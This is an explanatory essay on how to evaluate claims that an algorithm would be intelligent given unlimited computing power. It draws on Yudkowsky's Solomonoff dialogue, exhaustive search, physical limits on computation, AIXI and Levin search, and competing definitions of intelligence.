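# Claims that an algorithm would be intelligent given unlimited computing power, and how to evaluate them

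## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

An unlimited-computing claim is a claim that a given algorithm would achieve a given result with unlimited computing power. In artificial intelligence, the result is often intelligence. Elsewhere in computer science, it is usually narrower, such as a perfect game of chess. These claims are hard to judge because the algorithm usually needs a larger computer than anyone can build, so nobody can test it by running it. Mathematicians have nonetheless proved some of them.

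In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a fictional computer scientist named Ashley argues against such claims. The other speaker, Blaine, admires a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Blaine has just said that, given infinite computing power, this method would come up with hypotheses unaided and find the best one to fit any body of facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and dangers of advanced AI, first posted the dialogue in December 2015. The older text survives as *Solomonoff induction* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles.

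Ashley doesn't believe the claim. People have claimed before to automate the work Newton did in inventing mechanics, and Ashley thinks those demonstrations were rigged. Ashley is even more suspicious of a claim that depends on an impossible computer. In Ashley's example, a researcher in good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI) builds a semantic network, a store of labelled links between named concepts, and announces that it would be intelligent "on a computer so large that, conveniently, nobody can ever test their theory". GOFAI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, uses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that people write. Because nobody can run the test, the researcher can never be proved wrong. Ashley adds that any crackpot could make the same boast about any program by choosing a computer big enough to make it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would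 show it to be false.

Blaine is a little hurt and asks, "Do I really strike you as that much of a charlatan?", but concedes that the remark about crackpots is sensible. Later in the conversation, Blaine gives a substantive answer, saying "we have theorems". Solomonoff induction predicts using a weighted mixture of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones, and Blaine says mathematicians have proved that it would predict better than Ashley or the mathematician Terence Tao. Ashley remains very sceptical but is willing to hear the proof.

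The two positions are compatible. Ashley objects to believing a claim merely because somebody has made it, and Blaine answers that in this case somebody has done more than assert it. Neither can settle the matter from the words "on a large enough computer", which a crank and a mathematician may both use, so they have to look at the rest of the sentence.

### Algorithm, result, computing power

Written out, the claim has three parts:

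> Algorithm A would achieve result G with computing power C.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so explicit that a machine can carry them out without any judgement. Long division is an algorithm, but "think hard about the problem" isn't, because it doesn't specify what steps to take. Computing power is the number of elementary steps a program can take, such as comparing two numbers or copying a symbol, and the amount of memory it can use.

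Data and contact with the world are separate resources from computing power, but it is easy to count them as part of it by mistake. Ashley raises a similar problem in the dialogue when Blaine offers an example of prediction: the sun has risen on the last million days, so what is the probability that it rises tomorrow? Ashley replies that this is a tidy problem only if a programmer has already encoded each sunrise as a 1. Someone looking at the horizon sees a gold ball, not a number. If a person does the encoding, that person has done a good part of the work credited to the computer. Blaine accepts the point and changes the input to the raw feed of a robot's camera, 1920 by 1080 pixels sixty times a second, or about 66 megabits a frame, which makes clear what the program has to work with.

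A claimant can leave any of the three parts vague, and one vague part is enough to leave nothing definite to believe.

The result is the part of the claim most easily left vague. When Blaine asks how Ashley would "do epistemology" (work out what is true about the world) with infinite computing power, Ashley answers in the voice of a machine that the problem is "not crisply specified". Blaine rephrases the task as constructing an accurate map of reality, and Ashley still finds it underspecified. "Be intelligent" is no better specified, since it could mean passing as human in conversation, doing original physics, or running a household. Two people could agree that a program would be intelligent on a big enough machine and still expect it to do quite different things.

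The term "computing power" can be just as vague, since "large enough" doesn't specify an amount. It could mean ten times the largest machine now running, or a machine too large to fit in the universe. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky guesses that someone clever might get about 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of this universe, and that getting more would require going far beyond known physics. Someone whose algorithm needs 10³⁰ steps is therefore asking us to assume something very different from someone whose algorithm needs vastly more than 10¹⁰⁰, though both can say "if only we had the computing power".

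Vagueness about the algorithm is harder to spot because a program with a technical name sounds definite. The semantic network is a good example.

### A semantic network with five links

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with the philosopher John Haugeland, Pagondiotis recalls that Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" in a 1985 book, when the approach was still dominant. Wikipedia's *Symbolic artificial intelligence* lists semantic networks among the approach's standard tools, along with logic programming and systems of if-then rules.

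For Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, what all such networks have in common is a graph that represents knowledge: a set of nodes, with arcs that connect them. He traces the idea back to a tree of categories that the philosopher Porphyry drew in the third century, and the name to a 1956 proposal by Richard Richens for translating languages by machine. A very small network might consist of these links:

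- canary *is a* bird
- penguin *is a* bird
- bird *is an* animal
- bird *has* wings
- bird *can* fly

Suppose someone asks whether a canary has wings. The program searches for a link from "canary" to "wings" and finds none. It then follows the "is a" link from "canary" up to "bird", finds a link to "wings" there, and returns yes. This rule, that whatever is true of a type is also true of its subtypes, is called inheritance. By applying it wherever it fits, the program can derive six statements that nobody typed in, which are that canaries and penguins are each animals, have wings, and can fly.

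One of the six is false, because penguins don't fly. A person usually fixes this by adding a link that cancels the inherited property. In Sowa's example, an elephant named Clyde is assumed to be grey until we learn that he is a royal elephant, a subtype to which the default colour doesn't apply.

On a computer a trillion times faster, the program would derive the same six statements sooner, and the one about penguins would still be false. There is nothing else for it to derive. The program makes this error because its network is missing a fact about penguins, so it lacks data rather than speed.

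A defender can fairly reply that the claim was about a network with far more than five links. Margaret Masterman's Cambridge group designed the first systems called semantic networks. She drew up a list of 100 primitive concepts, such as Folk, Stuff and Do, and the group used them to define a conceptual dictionary of 15,000 entries. A large computer could store a billion entries, but the extra memory wouldn't supply them. Somebody would have to write them, or some procedure would have to collect them, and the researcher in Ashley's example has described neither.

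The defender may instead have a different sort of network in mind. Sowa describes six common kinds. Some only store definitions, while others have attached procedures that draw inferences or search for patterns. In what he calls learning networks, new examples add or remove links, or change numerical weights on them. Such a network starts to resemble a neural network, which most people would class as a rival to GOFAI. Sowa concedes that the boundaries are too vague for any exact definition of a semantic network. So a researcher who says "my semantic network would be intelligent" has so far named a way of storing information. The algorithm is whatever the program does with that information, and depending on what that is, faster hardware could matter a great deal or not at all.

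### Sorting a list by trying every order

All three parts of the claim can be specified exactly, as a simple example shows. Exhaustive search means trying candidate answers one at a time until one passes a check. To sort a list of numbers this way, a program writes out each possible order of the list, compares neighbouring numbers, and stops when no number is larger than the one after it.

Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program might first try 3, 1, 2, which fails at the first comparison because 3 is larger than 1. It might then try 3, 2, 1, which also fails, then 1, 3, 2, which fails at the second comparison, and then 1, 2, 3, which passes. The list has six possible orders, because any of the three numbers can come first, either of the remaining two can come second, and the last place is then settled. In general, *n* different items have *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders, written *n*! and called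 "*n* factorial", and this number grows very quickly as *n* increases.

An ordinary sorting method avoids almost all of this work. Merge sort, for example, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then combines the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. The table compares the two methods, generously assuming that a computer can produce and check a billion orders every second.

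| Items in the list | Possible orders | Time to try them all | Most comparisons merge sort needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 billionths of a second | 3 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years | 69 |
| 60 | about 8 × 10⁸¹ | about 10⁶⁵ years | 297 |
| 70 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁸³ years | 363 |

A computer a billion times faster than the one in the table would go through every order of twenty items in under three seconds. The extra speed would make no practical difference for sixty. At seventy items, the number of orders exceeds the 10¹⁰⁰ computations that Yudkowsky guesses might be possible using the whole universe, yet a person could sort seventy numbered cards by merging in an afternoon.

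The claim "this program would sort sixty items on a large enough computer" is true, and we can prove it without having the computer. Sixty items have a finite number of orders, at least one of which is ascending. The program reaches every order unless it stops first, and it stops only at an ascending one, so it must eventually stop with a sorted list. The proof also gives an upper bound for C, because the program checks at most 60! orders and makes at most 59 comparisons for each.

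This matters for Ashley's complaint because a program that sorts sixty items by going through all the orders can no more be tested by running it than the researcher's semantic network can. If that were the flaw in the semantic network claim, the sorting claim would have it too. The sorting claim differs in that it comes with an algorithm anyone can write in a few lines, a result anyone can check, and an argument showing that the algorithm produces that result.

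The proof establishes what would happen on the impossible computer, but it is not evidence that a more efficient method exists or that anyone is near to finding one. John Maxwell, a reader who commented under Yudkowsky's dialogue, gave sorting by trying every order as an example of a solution that is absurdly wasteful and need not resemble the practical one. Merge sort never runs through complete orders of the list, so it is not a faster version of the exhaustive program. Proving the exhaustive program correct would not bring anyone closer, at least in any obvious way, to thinking of merge sort.

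### From sorting to intelligence

Perfect chess by exhaustive search is similar to the sorting case. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would follow every legal line of play to the end of the game and choose its move accordingly. The rules of chess define legal moves and wins, so the algorithm and the result are both exact. The search would need a finite amount of computing power, but far too much to be practical.

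The claim about Ashley's semantic network is far less precise. The algorithm is unstated, "intelligent" could mean almost anything, and the computer can be as large as the researcher needs.

The claim that a neural network would become intelligent if someone made it large enough falls somewhere between them, and it has the highest stakes today. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes step by step until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The algorithm can be quite definite, since people have written the code and run it at smaller sizes. The predicted result is often as loosely specified as in Ashley's example. A company may be able to buy enough computing power to build and test the next size up, but nobody may have named the size at which the network is supposed to become intelligent. Larger networks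 also tend to be trained on more examples, so any improvement may come partly from the extra data.

The question is which of these claims deserve belief, and on what grounds, when nobody can run the program to see whether it works. The computer's nonexistence is not enough reason to reject them all, because that would also rule out the chess program and the sorting program, which do work as described. Nor is a claim more credible because it is worded like a theorem.

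## What "unlimited computing power" can mean

"Enough computing power" can mean at least five different amounts. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with an example of a task that would require each.

| Amount of computing power | A task that takes that much | gjm's stage |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more than exists now | Training the next larger neural network | 4 |
| The most that physics allows | Sorting about 80 items by trying every order | 3 |
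| Finite, but more than physics allows | Running every program of up to 1,000 bits for a million steps | 2 |
| Endless, with answers that settle in the limit | Making Solomonoff's predictions | 1 |
| A hypercomputer, which completes infinitely many steps | Deciding whether any given ordinary program ever stops | 1 |

The last column refers to a list that a reader called gjm posted in a comment on Yudkowsky's Solomonoff dialogue. The list gives the stages people might go through in learning to program a task. At stage 0 they have no idea how to do it. At stage 1 they could do it with literally infinite computing power, at stage 2 with a finite but absurdly large amount, at stage 3 with all the matter in the universe turned into a computer, and at stage 4 with several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than we have. At stage 5 they have a program for realistic hardware.

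gjm suggests that each stage may take a comparable advance in understanding. If so, Solomonoff induction, which gets us from stage 0 to stage 1, is one step out of five, and each of the other four may need an insight as large as the first. People can sometimes skip stages. Sorting a hundred items by trying every order belongs at stage 2, and merge sort gets from there to stage 5 with a single idea. That still fits gjm's main point, since the later idea did nearly all the useful work.

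### The most that physics allows

The amount in the first row keeps growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about a million. The trend may not last, but if a claim requires a million times today's computing power, people might conceivably build that much.

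Physics limits this growth. Under a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system's energy determines the maximum number of times per second it can change a bit from 0 to 1. A one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, even if all its mass were available as energy. Bremermann's limit is another bound on the speed of computation, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the constraints on any future AI.

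In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same theorem to all the matter within the horizon, the region we could have received information from since the big bang. He estimates the energy of that matter and calculates how many operations it could have powered over the age of the universe. His answer is about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. For comparison, he estimates that all man-made computers up to about 2001 had performed no more than roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations, and says he erred on the high side.

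Exhaustive methods use up even Lloyd's total of 10¹²⁰ operations on small problems. If checking one order of a list took a single operation, that total would be enough to sort 80 items by trying every order, but not 81. Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games is coincidentally also about 10¹²⁰.

Searching through programs takes even more computing power. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, counting every string of 0s and 1s as a program. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, about the length of a short sentence. If the whole universe had spent its history running these programs for one step each, it would have reached about one in every 2 × 10¹⁸¹ by now. It could have run one step of every program up to at most 397 bits long, or about fifty characters.

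Waiting wouldn't help much. In Lloyd's model, the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older could have done a hundred times as many. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so a search with a hundred times as many operations could cover programs only about seven bits longer, which is less than one character.

As with sorting, these figures measure only the cost of trying everything, and there may be far cheaper ways to find a useful program.

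### Tasks that no ordinary computer can do

A large enough computer could finish all the tasks in the first three rows, even if it would not fit in the universe. Other tasks are impossible for any ordinary computer, however large. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

We can't always find out whether a program will ever stop by running it. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. If such a number exists, we will eventually see the program stop. If none exists, then even after a trillion years we will know only that it hasn't stopped yet.

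An argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no method can always tell whether a program will stop. Suppose a program H could. We could then use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "it runs for ever", D stops at once.

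When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H answers that it stops, and it stops if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what we supposed H could do. The argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so no finite increase in either one affects it.

A hypercomputer could solve this problem by running the program through infinitely many steps and checking whether it ever stopped. But the same argument, with D now a hypercomputer program, shows that no hypercomputer of that kind could always tell whether programs for such hypercomputers stop. A more powerful machine could, but it couldn't always tell whether its own kind of program stops. Mathematicians call the resulting series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. Each level consists of what an ordinary computer could do if it could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting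 questions about the level below. The hierarchy has no highest level, so assuming a hypercomputer still leaves the amount of computing power partly unspecified.

### Answers that settle in the limit

A weaker kind of success lies between the ordinary computer and the hypercomputer. Suppose a program prints "runs for ever" as its first guess about another program, then runs that program and changes the guess to "stops" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct, but while the screen still shows "runs for ever", nobody can tell whether that is the final answer.

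Computer scientists call such a result limit computable. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the general case, in which a program may revise each bit of its output, but only finitely many times. There may be no way to calculate a time by which the revisions will end.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats limit computability as the minimum standard for a theory of a perfect agent. A limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, a program we can interrupt at any time to read a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is. The paper argues that an ideal that isn't limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

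Solomonoff's predictions pass this test. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), a companion paper by the same two authors, places several versions of his method in the hierarchy and shows that the standard probability for the next symbol is limit computable. An ordinary computer can approach this probability by running more and more programs for longer and longer. It can't calculate the exact value, because a short program that has produced nothing so far may later match all the data, and its weight would change the prediction.

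AIXI is a harder case. Hutter defines it as an agent that uses such a mixture of programs to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter first show that no ordinary program can be AIXI, using an argument similar to the one about D. If AIXI were an ordinary program, some environment could run a copy of it and give a reward of 0 until the agent did something the copy would not do, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own behaviour. But its mixture gives this environment some positive weight, so doing something else would have a higher expected reward. AIXI would then not be choosing the action with the highest expected reward, which contradicts its definition.

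The original version of AIXI, which plans over an unlimited future, isn't limit computable either, at least for some choices of the reference computer that determines which programs count as short. Leike and Hutter trace this to two sources.

One problem is ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, it makes no difference which one the agent takes, but a program that looks for the best action may never find out that they are tied. Better and better estimates will eventually reveal any difference between the two values, but if there is none, the estimates only keep getting closer. The solution is to accept an action that is nearly the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, it is enough to estimate each value to within 0.005 and choose the action with the higher estimate.

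The other source is that the original formula counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent can choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward and then nothing, forever. An agent that follows the original formula takes the second action, because the formula ignores the reward of 1. Leike and Hutter replace the formula with one that counts every reward the agent receives.

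With both changes, there is a limit-computable version of AIXI for any reference computer and any error we choose, however small. This is a gain, but "approximation" has a weaker sense here than it does in engineering. We know how many digits of π a pocket calculator gives, but we can't in general tell when the approximate AIXI has settled on an action within the chosen error of the best, although it eventually does. Leike and Hutter show that for some reference computers even the approximate agent is uncomputable in the ordinary sense, which means that no program can work out its action and then stop.

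### Guarantees "up to a constant"

Some theorems in this area limit how long a program that does finish can take. Often the result is that a method is as fast as the best possible one "up to a constant". Whether such a theorem is useful on a real machine depends on the size of the constant.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reviews Levin search, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs until one passes. A program *l* bits long gets 1/2ˡ of the time, so each extra bit halves its share.

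Therefore, if some program of length *l* can find and verify the answer in time *t*, Levin search will find an answer within time 2ˡ × *t*. This holds even if nobody knows which program that is, or that it exists. The next table shows this time limit when the program needs one second.

| Length of the good program | Levin search finishes within |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 36 million years |
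| 100 bits | 4 × 10²² years |
| 1,000 bits | 3 × 10²⁹³ years |

The factor 2ˡ counts as a constant because it depends on the good program and not on the number to be factored. As the numbers get longer, the good program takes more time, and the limit on Levin search's running time grows in the same proportion. Levin search therefore stays within a constant factor of the best factoring method anyone will ever invent, even though nothing about factoring is built into it.

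On a real machine, with a good program of 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees an answer within about 10³⁰¹ seconds. The crudest method of factoring, which tries each possible divisor up to the square root, would finish within that time for every number of up to about 620 digits at a billion divisions a second, yet it becomes hopelessly slow for much smaller numbers. A faster computer helps little. One that is a billion times faster would allow for a good program 30 bits longer in the same time, and a decade of fourfold yearly growth in computing power would allow for one 20 bits longer.

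The limit is only an upper bound, and the search may happen to find a shorter program. Hutter points out that researchers have successfully applied Levin search to rather difficult machine learning problems when they used it carefully. Those results are evidence about the particular problems tackled, but the theorem alone gave no reason to expect such successes.

Hutter's own algorithm removes the enormous multiplying factor. It starts from any program or exact mathematical specification of a problem, and divides its time three ways. It uses a tenth to list every possible proof in a formal system, looking for proofs that some other program gives the same results within a stated time. It uses another tenth to calculate those time limits for the input at hand. It uses the remaining eight tenths to run whichever program currently has the shortest time limit, in bursts that double in length.

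Hutter proves that this takes at most five times the proved time limit of the best such program, plus two further terms. The first is the time needed to calculate the time limit, which is often small for large inputs but has an exponential factor of its own. The second is the fixed number of steps needed to find the proof, which is at least 40 × 2^(*m*+1) times a quantity that grows with *m*², where *m* is the length of the proof in bits. Even a 1,000-bit proof, which would be very short for a full formal proof that a program is correct and fast, would take more than 10³⁰² steps to find, compared with Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ for the universe.

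The exponential term is now added to the running time once instead of multiplying it. For large enough problems that is a huge improvement, but "large enough" here means problems that would take more computation than the universe can perform. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the paper partly as a warning about notation that omits constants, under which 10⁴² counts as the same as 1. He also hopes that better methods of finding proofs could shrink the constants. If somebody managed that, the program would be usable largely because of the new method.

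### What extra computing power cannot supply

A hypercomputer could instantly list all million possible combinations for a safe with a six-digit code, but it could not identify the one that opens it, because nothing in its memory distinguishes that combination from the others. Somebody would have to try them on the dial, which could take 58 days at five seconds a try. Knowing the owner's birthday might shorten the search, but the birthday is additional data that no amount of calculation would produce.

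Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction for advanced AI. They note that the physical world runs at its own speed, so when researchers can't simulate something precisely enough, such as the weather, a living organism or an economy, they have to wait for the experiment. Building things also takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which limits how well any system can predict or control what happens next, however much it calculates.

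However, when people can write down all the relevant rules, a computer can use computing power to generate data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of each game determine what follows from every move. How far this extends is an open question. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text for training later this decade. They think that simulations, and programs that learn by interacting with an environment, may make up the shortfall, but they leave this as a question for research. A simulation can replace an experiment only to the extent that someone has built the relevant facts into it.

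Unlimited computing power doesn't supply a goal either. In Leike and Hutter's account of AIXI, the environment sends the agent a number, the reward, after every action, and the mathematics takes that reward as given. Whoever sets up the rewards decides the agent's goal. They also have to decide how much a reward today counts against one next year, and Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no uniquely correct way to do this when a task has no fixed end. More computing power would make the agent better at collecting whatever reward it gets. Hutter's fastest algorithm also needs its users to specify the problem exactly before it can start. "Be intelligent" is a poorly specified problem, and Hutter writes that his theorem doesn't help at all with those.

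### AIXI and physics as upper bounds

*From AGI to ASI* uses these impossible machines as upper limits. It discusses the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability of a median human at most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. It places AIXI at the top of the scale. AIXI by definition has the highest possible average score across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Increasingly capable machines can approach that score, but no machine that can be built will reach it.

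AIXI sets a ceiling on average performance, but Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program, such as a large neural network, may well beat it on a particular set of tests. Adding computing power is also not necessarily a good way to approach that ceiling, because they say the crudest approximations to AIXI would need very rapidly growing resources for each equal improvement.

The physical limits in the report are a different kind of ceiling because they apply to the machine rather than its score. They include the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, Bremermann's limit on computing speed, and a bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. The report uses them to argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but concedes that they don't readily show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing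 or simulating a whole human brain, is possible. One possible reason is that the limits are so high. Lloyd's ceiling for the universe is nearly ninety orders of magnitude above everything that computers had done by 2001, so machines could improve enormously without getting close to it.

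## Whether a program that searches everything would be intelligent

On a large enough computer, Shannon's chess program would never lose a game it could have won or drawn. Whether it would be intelligent depends on what the word means. Some researchers use "intelligent" to describe only how well something performs. Others think that getting answers by trying everything bypasses what the word describes. A claim that a program "would be intelligent" can therefore be true under one definition and false under another, even if people agree about what the program would do.

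### Definitions that count only performance

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer the most exact definition in terms of performance. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

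> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
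- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose only three environments existed, whose shortest programs were 3, 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in each would score about 0.079, while a specialist that earned all the reward in the most complex environment and none in the others would score about 0.001.

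For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below an extremely simple learner that records how much reward has followed each action, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but unlike Deep Blue, it can learn at least something in almost any environment.

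The weights are open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on which reference computer runs the shortest programs, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing it can reverse the order of two agents. K is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

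The formula has no term for the time or memory an agent uses, which matters more for claims about unlimited computing power. The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent takes to choose each action. If one program chooses its actions in a second and another chooses the same actions after a trillion years, the two are the same π and have the same score.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing out of their definition of intelligence. They consider several definitions that mention limited resources, and call the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they aren't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and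 solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They do care about efficiency, but treat it separately, as the amount of intelligence achieved per unit of computing.

The rat example is persuasive, but it involves a much smaller difference in scale. A human brain is less than a thousand times heavier than a rat's, while an exhaustive program can easily need 10³⁰⁰ times as many steps as a good one. Someone could agree about the rat and still think that the larger difference matters.

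If we accept the definition, a program that searches everything can be intelligent. AIXI, which takes every program into account, has the highest possible score.

### Definitions that include economy

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of GOFAI, took nearly the opposite view in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They described a problem as having two parts, a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. One of their examples is a simple equation, such as 7X + 3 = 4X + 18. A generator could try 0, 1, 2 and so on, reaching the answer, 5, on the sixth attempt. Or it could subtract 4X from both sides, subtract 3, and divide by 3, which gives 5 in three steps. If we replace 18 with 15,003, the answer becomes 5,000. Trying numbers in turn then takes 5,001 attempts, while the algebra still takes three steps.

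Newell and Simon would not call the number-trying generator intelligent, though it always finds the answer when that answer is a whole number. They credit the algebraic one with considerable intelligence because it uses the form of the equation to decide what to do next. In their view, the job of intelligence is to keep the number of possibilities a program has to search from growing explosively. They point out that the chess programs of their day sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. The grandmasters played better, so the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

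On this view, a system can show intelligence only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. Newell and Simon say that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can search for them more intelligently than another, although one may be luckier. The safe with a six-digit code is an example if the owner chose the code at random.

They can also imagine machines that could search an exponentially growing tree without slowing down, but they confine their theory to systems with scarce computing resources. A machine without that limit would have no need for the selectivity they call intelligence, though they don't say it would play chess badly or get its sums wrong.

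In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. A system in this position has to act before it has considered everything and deal with tasks that nobody prepared it for. Taken literally, Wang's definition rules out any machine that has all the computing power it needs, however well it performs.

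The computer scientist Stuart Russell separates the two ideas with the terms calculative rationality and bounded optimality. A program has calculative rationality if it would eventually return the best decision, given the information it had at the start. The exhaustive chess program has this property, but in a game with a two-hour clock it would run out of time while still working out its first move, and would lose to a beginner. A program has bounded optimality if no other program for the same machine would do better in the same environment, taking thinking time into account. A bounded optimal chess program for a laptop would look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate who would be winning, and choose a move.

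Whether a program is boundedly optimal depends on the machine it runs on. On a computer fast enough to follow every line of play within two hours, no chess program could be better than the exhaustive one at securing the best result that a position allows. Russell's stricter term therefore doesn't rule out exhaustive search in principle. But we can't judge from a program's success on the imaginary computer whether it is a good program for the laptop.

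François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

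Chollet's reason is that skill alone can be misleading. With unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by programmers, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to cope with a new one. Deep Blue is a fair example. Its engineers gave it a great deal of chess knowledge, but Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules changed, it would be useless without much human help, whereas Kasparov would still be formidable.

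In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence is only efficiency in learning, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of it.

Chollet's definition of intelligence lists knowledge and experience but not computing steps, although people often group him with those who object to brute force. A program might see three worked examples of a puzzle and try every short program until it finds one that reproduces all three. By Chollet's definition, it could count as highly intelligent because it learned from very little, even if it needed an enormous computer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) goes further and assumes unlimited data and computing power when evaluating learning efficiency, so any remaining difference between two AI systems must lie in their algorithms.

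On this point, Chollet is closer to Legg and Hutter than to Newell and Simon. Legg and Hutter note that their measure also favours agents that learn quickly from past data, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Philosophers' standard example for testing whether performance is enough for intelligence is a machine that looks up its responses in a table. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 asking whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that a definition of thinking must also involve how the machine arrives at its responses. McCarthy mentioned in passing that a machine might pass Turing's test by looking everything up in a table, and the philosopher Ned Block gave the idea its first thorough treatment in 1981.

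Block begins with every possible conversation of up to an hour, keeps only those in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person, and stores them on a tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next sentence from that conversation. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass the test, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because he thinks that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it.

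The table would be too large to build. A hundred words take less than a minute to say. If each could be any of 20,000 words, there would be 20,000¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴³⁰. Most of them are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, while Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the visible universe could store 10⁹⁰ bits.

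McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates how large a lookup table would have to be to cover a whole conversation. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. With fifty turns each, that comes to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but his figures multiply out to the larger number.) He also argues that programmers can't shrink the table enough to matter with a few tricks, such as storing the judge's name once and inserting it where needed. Shrinking it that much would take serious research on language and reasoning, and the result would no longer be a table.

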